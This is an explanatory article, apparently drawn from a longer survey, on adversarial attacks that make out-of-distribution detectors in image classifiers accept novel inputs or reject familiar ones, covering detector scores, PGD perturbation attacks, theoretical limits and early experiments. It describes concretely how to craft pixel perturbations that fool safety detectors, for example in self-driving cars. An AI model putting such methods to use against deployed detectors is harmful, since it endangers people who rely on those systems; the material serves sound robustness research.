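# Attacks that evade or trigger out-of-distribution detectors

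## How an out-of-distribution detector works and where it can be attacked

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes that its developers chose before training. A traffic-sign classifier in a car might have one class for stop signs, one for yield signs and one for each speed limit. If the camera captures something else, such as a mailbox, the classifier still returns one of these classes because it has no way to answer "none of these". Developers add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to catch such inputs. The detector estimates how closely an input resembles the training data, lets familiar (in-distribution) inputs through, and sends novel (out-of-distribution) inputs to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, a simpler backup system, a refusal or a safe stop.

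Most work on detectors concerns unusual inputs that turn up by chance. An attacker is a harder problem because they can search for inputs on which the detector errs. They can alter a novel input until the detector accepts it (an evasion attack) or alter a familiar input until the detector rejects it (a triggering attack). How far developers can protect detectors against these attacks is a research question and, in the European Union, partly a legal one, because Article 15 of the AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems.

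### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ of an input $x$ into shares of a whole:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The shares are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities, and researchers usually call the largest one the model's confidence. But the formula only compares the classes with one another. A picture that looks slightly more like a stop sign than like anything else on the list can get a high share for "stop sign" even if it doesn't look like a sign at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this partly to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small difference in the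 logits becomes a large difference in the output. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

In one large family of networks, overconfidence far from the training data comes from the architecture as well as the softmax. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, t)$ for an incoming value $t$. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Each logit then changes at a constant rate,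 and the one with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the confidence tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have logits with identical linear coefficients within a region, a condition that ordinary training would hardly ever violate.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledged this and also measured confidence on images. Their network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, had an average confidence of 95% on new CIFAR-10 images and 80% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also scaled up noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Confidence stayed above 95% on 99.9% of the clipped images.

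Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose output depends on distances to stored training points, avoid this overconfidence by giving nearly equal shares to all classes when an input is far from those points. The image classifiers in common use are not of this type. Detectors can still work with them because their confidence, though a poor estimate of the chance of being right, tends to be lower on novel inputs, as the gap between 0.95 and 0.80 shows.

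### Thresholds, fallbacks and two measures of quality

A detector gives each input a score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. Here a high score means the input is familiar, so the detector accepts the input if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. A rejection may set off a warning or call for human intervention (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*). *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving system that alerts the driver and hands over control when it meets an unfamiliar scene.

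Developers generally set the threshold from familiar data because they can't collect a sample of everything novel. They usually choose the value that 95% of held-out familiar inputs score above. Even without an attack, the detector then sends 500 of every 10,000 familiar inputs to the fallback. If 100 novel inputs arrive alongside those 10,000 and the detector catches 70, the fallback receives 570 cases, of which 500 are ordinary traffic signs. A few extra rejections caused by an attacker would be hard to notice among them. Lowering the threshold sends fewer cases to the fallback but lets more mailboxes through.

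Researchers measure a detector's quality mainly with two figures. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one. For example, if three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two novel ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector ranks novel inputs above familiar ones more often than not. This rarely happens by accident but is a realistic outcome under attack.

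### Four scores

The simplest score is the confidence itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline under the name maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x)$$

Suppose a sign reader has three classes (stop, yield, speed limit) and returns the logits 4, 1 and 0 for a picture of a mailbox. The exponentials are about 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.32, so the score is 54.60 / 58.32, or 0.936. Suppose a real stop sign gives the logits 10, 7 and 6. Each is six higher, but the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the score is again 0.936 and no threshold on it can separate the two pictures.

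Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the information the softmax discards. They define an energy that is low for familiar inputs, and flip its sign so that high again means familiar:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. The mailbox then scores $\log 58.32 \approx 4.07$ and the stop sign 10.07, so any threshold in between tells them apart. In a similar real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. They also show that the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal.

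Switching from MSP to energy cut a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 across six out-of-distribution datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but MSP had the higher AUROC on house numbers and textures. The theorem about ReLU networks also applies to energy. If the largest logit has a positive growth rate along the ray, scaling up the input raises the energy score without limit.

A different approach looks inside the network, at the list of numbers $h(x)$ that the next-to-last layer produces, known as features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features spread around those averages. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

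$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images hardly vary. The method doesn't use the softmax output because that output rises with distance from the boundary between classes. A mailbox whose features lie far out on the stop-sign side gets a high softmax share, but it gets a low Mahalanobis score because it is also far from the average stop sign. The full method of Lee and colleagues also combines scores from several layers and makes a small change to the input before scoring. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, these two additions lowered the FPR95 from 45.5% to 3.6%, compared with 67.5% for MSP.

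The small input change comes from ODIN, a detector by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN modifies the MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a large temperature before the softmax, and it nudges every pixel value by a small amount $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the score:

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \eta \, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = S(\tilde{x};T)$$

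At $T = 1$ the softmax saturates, so the score is near 1 whether the top logit's lead is large or very large. At $T = 1000$ the score sits just above $1/K$ and rises almost in proportion to the top logit's lead over the average logit, so it still separates the two cases. The nudge helps because it tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of novel ones. With both changes, the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network against cropped images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 other classes, fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images held out from each novel dataset, and Lee and colleagues objected that developers often have no such sample. Liang and colleagues reported that which novel images they tuned on made little difference.

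How the scores rank depends on the network, the data and the measure. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested three of the four on a single CIFAR-10 network, without any attack, and averaged the results over six novel datasets. ODIN did best, with an FPR95 of 25.8% and an AUROC of 93.9%. The Mahalanobis score had a better FPR95 than MSP (31.0% against 51.7%) but a worse AUROC (88.5% against 91.6%). A developer who chose between those two by AUROC would have picked MSP, which let through far more novel images at the usual threshold.

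### The mailbox and the stop sign

Chen and colleagues also use the traffic-sign reader to introduce the two attacks. In an evasion attack, someone slightly alters the picture of a mailbox so that its score rises above the threshold. The detector accepts it, the classifier, which must choose from its list, returns "stop sign", and the car brakes for a mailbox. In a triggering attack, someone alters the picture of a real stop sign so that its score falls below the threshold. The detector rejects a sign that the classifier might have read correctly, and the car does not act on it. Chen and colleagues call these outlier and inlier attacks, and Stoica and colleagues call them score-maximising and score-minimising attacks.

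The harm from a triggering attack depends on the fallback. If a car's detector rejects a stop sign, the car may drive on, suddenly hand control to the driver, or halt in the middle of traffic. In a hospital, the same attack may only add one scan to a doctor's queue. Evasion bypasses the fallback, so a better fallback doesn't help against it.

Both attacks target the detector, whereas "adversarial example" usually means an input altered to make the *classifier* err, such as a stop sign that it reads as a speed limit. The detector may well accept such an input. Chen and colleagues tested this by altering CIFAR-10 images to fool the classifier, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level out of 255. The detectors gave almost no protection. With thresholds set to reject 5% of unaltered images, the MSP detector rejected 10.8% of the altered ones, the Mahalanobis detector 7.1% and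 ODIN 4.0%.

Researchers disagree about whether that counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues think the detectors were right, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Lee and colleagues treat altered images as abnormal inputs that a detector should catch. They adapted their own detector to the task with examples of attacked images, and it caught 95.8% of the images from one well-known attack while accepting 95% of normal ones. Hein and colleagues also describe adversarial examples as out-of-distribution, though only by a small distance.

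Rejecting an altered stop sign is correct if the sign counts as novel, but if it still counts as familiar, the rejection means a triggering attack has succeeded. Triggering attacks can therefore exist only under a definition that lets altered inputs remain familiar. Karunanayake and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues in using such a definition for robust detectors, under which a change within the permitted size never turns a familiar input into a novel one, or the reverse.

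### Integrity and availability

The division into two attacks is older than research on OOD detectors. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) applied it to spam filters and to intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for break-ins. An integrity attack gets hostile traffic classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable and its administrators may switch it off. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) narrowed availability attacks to denial of service, usually by getting the filter to block harmless inputs. Its example is a merchant who wants a competitor's customers blocked as intruders.

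Evasion attacks correspond to integrity attacks and triggering attacks to availability attacks, but papers differ on which inputs they call "positive". Barreno and colleagues use the word for hostile inputs, so a missed intrusion is a false negative. Papers on OOD detection mostly use it for familiar inputs, so an OOD input that the detector accepts is a false positive, which is what "FP" means in FPR95.

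Both papers also distinguish causative attacks, which corrupt the training data, from exploratory attacks, which look for weaknesses in the finished model without interfering with training. Altering a mailbox or a stop sign after training is exploratory. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues wrote that exploratory availability attacks on a system's learning component "are not common", and suspected that an attacker who wanted to deny service would find easier ways. This is still partly true, since anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. But they also described a case where such an attack would be worthwhile. Some spam filters ran slow image analysis on attachments, so a flood of emails with pictures could clog them. Human review is even slower, so a detector that falls back on it is a more attractive target than the filters of 2010.

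### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, the formula for the score and the threshold. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the output, which Barreno and colleagues call probing. The output may be the score or only the decision, and an outsider can sometimes infer the decision from behaviour, such as whether the car brakes. Some attackers fall in between, for example those who know the type of network but not its weights. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues followed standard security practice and assumed that the learning algorithm is public; in 2010 they advised overestimating the attacker when in doubt. That seems right for OOD detectors, because their scoring formulas are published and developers often attach them to networks that anyone can download.

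A limit on the size of the change keeps the exercise meaningful, because an attacker who could repaint the mailbox as a stop sign would prove nothing about the detector. The limit is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. In the most common version the attacker may add any pattern $\delta$ from the set

$$B(x, \epsilon) = \{\delta : |\delta_k| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } k, \text{ and } x + \delta \text{ is a valid image}\}$$

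On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each value by one brightness level, and a budget of 8/255 allows eight levels, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers, and tiny shifts in all of them can add up to a large shift in the score. This budget suits attackers who can edit the digital image before it reaches the model. It is a poor fit for a sticker on a real sign, which changes a few pixels by a lot and leaves the rest unchanged.

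To find a harmful pattern within the budget, researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), for which Chen and colleagues credit Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker first picks a quantity $J$ to increase. For evasion it is one that grows as the input looks more familiar to the detector, for triggering one that grows as it looks less so. The procedure then runs as follows:

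1. Start from a random pattern $\delta_0$ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to increase $J$.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\xi$ in that direction.
4. Cut back any value that has left the budget or the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In a formula, with $\Pi$ for the cutting back in step 4:

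$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(\delta_t + \xi \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x + \delta_t))\big)$$

For example, a pixel might have brightness 120, with a budget of eight levels and a step of two. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 125, 127 and then 129, which the procedure cuts back to 128, the most the budget allows. ODIN's perturbation is a single step of the same kind, which the defender applies to every input.

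PGD in this form needs the gradient and therefore white-box access. An attacker without that access has to estimate the gradient from queries or craft the pattern on a substitute model. PGD also searches only some of the patterns in the budget. Finding the exact worst-case error would require trying all of them, so, as Chen and colleagues note, an attack gives a lower bound on that error. A detector that withstands ten steps of PGD may fail after a hundred, or against an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular detector.

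## What mathematical arguments say about robust detection

Proofs can answer some of the questions that experiments with attacks leave open. Some proofs establish limits on all detectors, or on all those of a certain kind. Others guarantee that a learner that is allowed to decline to answer will make few mistakes.

### Inputs that are too close together

Suppose a familiar input $x$ and a novel input $z$ differ by at most $2\epsilon$ in every pixel value. Consider the image halfway between them:

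$$m = \frac{x+z}{2}$$

The average $m$ of the images $x$ and $z$ differs from each of them by at most $\epsilon$, and it is a valid image because the average of two valid brightness values is valid. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can therefore turn either image into $m$. If the detector accepts $m$, an evasion attack starting from $z$ succeeds. If it rejects $m$, a triggering attack starting from $x$ succeeds. No score, threshold or training method changes this. Deciding at random doesn't help either, because the two attacks' chances of success add up to 100%.

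The argument extends to whole datasets. If someone can pair familiar inputs with novel ones so that 30% of the pairs lie within $2\epsilon$, the success rates of the best evasion attack and the best triggering attack add up to at least 30%. The definition that makes triggering attacks possible also contradicts itself when $x$ and $z$ are this close, since $m$ would be familiar as an altered $x$ and novel as an altered $z$.

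Whether real data meet the condition depends on the budget. At 8/255, the two images can't differ by more than 16 brightness levels in any pixel value, so a pair is ruled out if even one pixel is red in one image and grey in the other. A photograph of a stop sign and one of a mailbox will almost never meet the condition. It is more plausible when familiar and novel inputs differ only in a faint detail, such as the early signs of a new disease on a scan.

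Larger budgets can also meet this condition. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points to a detector that its developers tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 8.9 in Euclidean distance. That is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. If a developer trained on nine digits and treated the tenth as novel, an attacker with this budget could turn many images of the tenth into familiar digits, and the halfway argument requires only half the budget needed to do that.

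If every familiar input is more than $2\epsilon$ away from every novel one, a perfect detector exists in principle: it accepts an input exactly when some familiar input lies within $\epsilon$ of it. Developers can't build this detector because they have only a sample of the familiar inputs. But its existence means that when a detector fails on ordinary photographs at a budget of 1/255 or 8/255, the cause is usually the score it has learned, not familiar and novel inputs being too close together.

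### Why moving the threshold does not help

Images that are far apart can still have similar scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 3 for familiar inputs and 0 for novel ones. A threshold of 1.355 accepts 95% of familiar inputs and about 9% of novel ones. If an attacker can move any score by 1.5 points, evasion attacks raise the acceptance of novel inputs from 9% to 56%.

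The developer could respond by raising the threshold by the same 1.5 points, to 2.855. This undoes the evasion attack but has a high price:

| | Threshold 1.355 | Threshold 2.855 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs accepted, no attack | 9% | 0.2% |
| Novel inputs accepted, evasion attack | 56% | 9% |
| Familiar inputs rejected, no attack | 5% | 44% |
| Familiar inputs rejected, triggering attack | 44% | 91% |

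Even without an attack, the fallback would now receive about 4,400 of every 10,000 ordinary traffic signs instead of 500. An attacker trying to flood the fallback would succeed nine times out of ten.

In both columns, the two rates under attack add up to 100%, as they would at any other threshold. An attack that shifts scores by 1.5 points covers half of the three-point gap between the means, so attacked novel and familiar inputs have the same distribution of scores, centred on 1.5. Changing the threshold therefore only trades errors on one kind of input for errors on the other. If the attacker alters both kinds, the AUROC falls from 98% to 50%.

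A developer can do better by widening the gap or by reducing how far an attack can move scores. If the attacker could move scores by only 0.5 points, evasion would raise acceptance at the original threshold to 20% instead of 56%. Training against attacks aims to reduce this movement, and certified bounds prove a limit on it for individual inputs.

### High confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks concerns the opposite situation, in which the novel input is very far from anything familiar. Once the scaled-up input $\alpha x$ has entered its final region, each logit $i$ has the form $\alpha r_i + b_i$, with a growth rate $r_i$ and a constant $b_i$. The confidence in the fastest-growing class $k$ is then

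$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne k} e^{\alpha (r_i - r_k) + b_i - b_k}}$$

Every difference $r_i - r_k$ is negative, so the sum shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows. For example, if two classes have growth rates of 2 and 1.5 and equal constants, the confidence rises from 62% at $\alpha = 1$ to 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$.

Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only delays this until $\alpha$ is larger. At a temperature of 1,000, the same network reaches 99.3% confidence at $\alpha = 10{,}000$. ODIN's small change to the pixels doesn't help, since it moves the input towards higher confidence. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high on these inputs. Hein and colleagues concluded that post-processing the softmax output is not enough, and that a remedy has to change the network or add a separate model of the data.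 The theorem doesn't cover the Mahalanobis score, which falls if the features keep growing with the input, because they then move away from every class average.

Special training reduces the problem but does not remove it. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise images, including noise altered by an attack. When they repeated their scaling test, this network typically needed a factor of 45.3, compared with 8.1 for an ordinary network. Only 3.4% of the clipped images kept a confidence above 95%, compared with nearly all for the ordinary network. The theorem is therefore not a serious barrier for images. It matters more for inputs without a natural maximum, such as sums of money, because an attacker may have room to scale them up.

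### From detecting altered inputs to classifying them

Tramèr proved that, if computing time is ignored, detecting that an image has been altered is not much easier than working out what it originally showed. Detection can withstand alterations at most twice as large as classification can.

The detector in this proof is a classifier with "reject" as an extra output. It counts as robust on a familiar input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and if, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, it returns either the correct label or a rejection. From any such detector Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$:

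1. Run the detector on the received input $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

Suppose $\hat{x}$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the original $x$. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. It may find a different input $x'$, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that can be:

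$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust up to $\epsilon$, so the label it gives $x'$ must be correct. Conversely, a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust up to $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 is an intractable optimisation problem, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that is both fast and robust. Tramèr uses the theorem as a plausibility check. The construction needs no additional training data, and there is evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector that implies a classifier more robust than any yet built therefore deserves suspicion.

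Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the reported results of 12 implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. For example, the results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector at a budget of 20/255 imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, where the best existing one reached 59%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the developers had tested their detectors against fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones.

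These results concern altered versions of familiar inputs. The theorem also applies unchanged to OOD detectors if the class labels are replaced with "familiar" and "novel", because the proof works for any set of labels. A system that could answer "familiar", "novel" or "altered" and was robust at $\epsilon$ would yield a plain OOD detector that withstands both evasion and triggering at $\epsilon/2$. If computing time is unlimited, adding an alarm for tampering can therefore at most double the size of the alterations that an OOD detector withstands.

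If the labels are the original classes, the theorem doesn't carry over to OOD detectors. An OOD detector that accepted all pictures of animals, altered or not, and rejected all pictures of house numbers would be perfectly robust, but it wouldn't help determine whether an altered picture shows a cat or a dog. The two kinds of detector also have conflicting tasks. Tramèr's may reject every altered familiar input, but when an OOD detector does so, each rejection is a successful triggering attack. Tramèr's argument is therefore no reason to doubt a strong result for an OOD detector, unless its developers also present it as a way to catch altered familiar inputs, as Lee and colleagues did.

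### Guarantees for learners that may abstain

Learning theorists have proved much more favourable results about classifiers that may abstain. In the setting of *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), a learner receives $n$ labelled training examples and later a batch of $n$ unlabelled test inputs. An attacker who knows the trained classifier may replace any of the test inputs with anything, so there is no perturbation budget. The learner then chooses which inputs to classify and which to reject.

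Their algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier $h$ and then looks for a rival that agrees with $h$ on all training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and looks for another rival. It stops when no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $r$ of the batch, leaving aside inputs it has already rejected. The true rule is itself a possible rival, so at that point $h$ can be wrong on at most a share $r$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, this works for

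$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

and the learner would also reject at most a share $r$ of the original test inputs, before the attacker's changes. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For $d = 10$, $\delta = 1\%$ and 100,000 examples of each kind, $r$ is 5.9%. With 1,000 of each it is 47%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can in general improve on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving the errors takes about four times as much data.

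The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true rule must belong to the class that the learner searches, and it must stay the same between training and testing. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, errors and rejections can be of the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, so 1% can become something like 10%. The learner must also see the whole batch before it decides, because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it repeatedly, and the repetition is visible only in the batch. Large neural networks generally have such a high VC dimension that $r$ would exceed 100% for any realistic amount of data.

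In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied inputs that arrive one at a time over $T$ rounds rather than in a batch. In each round, the attacker either injects an input or lets through a clean one drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner gives one of two labels or abstains, then sees the true label, but never finds out which inputs the attacker injected. A mistake is any wrong label or an abstention on a clean input.

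The simplest case is a rule that labels numbers by whether they exceed an unknown cut-off. The learner answers only when the examples so far determine the label, so it makes no mistakes. It abstains when a number falls in the gap between the highest number known to be below the cut-off and the lowest known to be above it. The $i$-th clean number falls in this gap with probability at most $2/i$, because it would have to be closer to the cut-off than all earlier clean numbers on its side. Over a million rounds, this adds up to fewer than 30 abstentions on clean inputs on average. The attacker can't raise this bound, because injected numbers come with correct labels and can only narrow the gap.

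For more complicated rules, this strategy may abstain far too often. If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can calculate how much uncertainty would remain if each of the two possible answers were correct. Goel and colleagues' algorithm abstains if a lot would remain in both cases. Otherwise it picks the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so if that answer is wrong, learning the correct one removes at least 40% of the uncertainty. They bound the expected number of mistakes by $d^2 \log T$ and the expected number of clean abstentions by $6d$, however many inputs the attacker injects.

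*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected inaccuracies in the arguments, kept these bounds, and extended the model to noisy labels for cut-off rules. With noise, a learner can't discard a candidate rule after a single contradicting label, but Heinzler still obtained guarantees similar to those for data without an attacker. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound for noise-free labels to $d \log(1+T)/\log(4/3)$ mistakes, with at most two expected clean abstentions. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, that is at most 480 mistakes.

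These bounds require exact knowledge of the clean distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026) say in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the necessary quantities in the obvious way would take $T^{O(d)}$ samples. They also proved that a learner without this knowledge can make on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ errors, even when $d = 1$. Their attacker divides the $T$ rounds into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks that look equally genuine, but only one contains clean data. In any round, abstaining and predicting then each have about a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of being an error.

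*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension in this harder setting, with errors on the order of $T^{3/4}$ against an attacker who fixes all injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to $\sqrt{dT}$ and showed that the trade-off can't improve further. Against an attacker who reacts to the learner, their bounds cover only classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. The bound for those contains the fifth power of the number of input values. This factor is about $3 \times 10^{17}$ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, so the bound is useless in practice.

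None of these results contradicts the halfway argument, because they all let the learner reject an altered familiar input without penalty. They do limit one kind of attack on availability, since an attacker can't get many unaltered inputs rejected by injecting others. Allowing rejections triggered by altering the input itself is reasonable in Blanchard and colleagues' example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next. If the processor abstains, it waits for the answer, as it would have done without guessing, whereas a car that rejects an altered stop sign may not have time to wait.

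### People who adapt to the abstention rule

Abstention may also change what attackers do. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, model this as a game in which a decision-maker first announces a classifier and a rule for abstaining. A person then chooses whether to misrepresent their data to get a positive decision, and larger changes subtract more from the person's utility. They prove that the best abstention rule never increases the decision-maker's expected loss, since never abstaining is one of the available rules.

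Their worked example is more informative about deterrence. People have a true value spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those above zero are qualified. Anyone can profitably misreport their value by up to $K$. The decision-maker's loss is 1 for a wrong decision and $c$ for an abstention. Without abstention, every unqualified person within $K$ of zero reports zero and passes, so the expected loss is 0.25 when $K = 1$. If $c = 0.3$, the decision-maker does best to abstain on all reported values between −1 and 1. No unqualified person can then profitably reach the accepted range, and the expected loss falls to 0.075. But qualified people with values below 1 now have to exaggerate to be accepted.

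When misreporting is easier, abstention can increase it. At $K = 3$, abstention still lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.325, but average misreporting by unqualified people rises from 0.5 to 0.625 because those who still try must misreport by more to reach the threshold. Above $K = 4$, everyone can reach any threshold and abstention doesn't reduce the loss. An attacker can change pixels in a digital image with almost no effort, so this last case is probably the closest to an evasion attack on a detector. The model has no counterpart to a triggering attack, since nobody in it gains from a rejection.

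## Experiments that make detectors accept novel inputs

Since 2019, researchers have run evasion attacks on most of the well-known detectors, usually with full access to the network. Undefended detectors fail even when the attacker can change each pixel by only a few brightness levels. This holds for small and large networks, for all four scores described earlier and for several newer ones. It is harder to say how badly they fail, because the experiments differ in which images the attacker alters and where in the system the attacker alters them.

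### What an evasion attack optimises

The simplest quantity for PGD to increase is the score itself, which Stoica and colleagues used. For detectors based on the softmax, such as MSP and ODIN, Chen and colleagues instead lowered the entropy of the output:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x) \log p_i(x)$$

Entropy is highest when all classes have equal shares and zero when one class has everything, so lowering it raises the confidence. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

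$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f_i} = -p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

Suppose another photograph of the mailbox gives logits of 2 for "stop", 1 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit". The confidence is 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.90 rejects the picture. The entropy is 0.83, and its derivatives with respect to the three logits are −0.28, 0.14 and 0.14, so the attack lowers the entropy by raising the "stop" logit and lowering the other two.

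Chen and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps, with both the budget and the step size set to 1/255. On a 32 × 32 picture of a mailbox, each step after the random start moves all 3,072 pixel values by one brightness level in the direction that lowers the entropy. Two moves in the same direction bring any value to the limit of the budget, so the later steps mostly correct values whose best direction has changed. If the logits end up at 5, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.98, and the detector accepts the mailbox while the classifier labels it a stop sign.

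Raising a logit by 3 in this way doesn't require a very sensitive network. If all 3,072 values change by 1/255 of the brightness range, the changes total about 12 times the full range. The logit then needs to rise by an average of only 0.25 for each value taken from black to full brightness.

The Mahalanobis detector needs a different objective because it doesn't use the softmax. In its full form it combines the scores $M_\ell(x)$ of several layers into an estimated probability that the input is familiar:

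$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x) + b)}}$$

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ and the constant $b$ come from a logistic regression on familiar and novel examples. Chen and colleagues' attack raises $q(x)$ by increasing $-\log(1 - q(x))$. In the mailbox example, each step changes the pixels to move the image's features closer to the average features of a training class, such as stop signs.

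The attack on the Mahalanobis detector omits the small change that the detector makes to the input before scoring, and the entropy objective omits ODIN's temperature scaling and its small change to the pixels. An attack that included these steps might succeed more often.

### Early tests on ODIN

An attacker may also want to choose which class the model assigns to a novel input. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) picked a random target class for each novel image and used PGD to raise the model's probability for that class. This also raises the model's confidence, so the same attack gets past a detector that relies on confidence.

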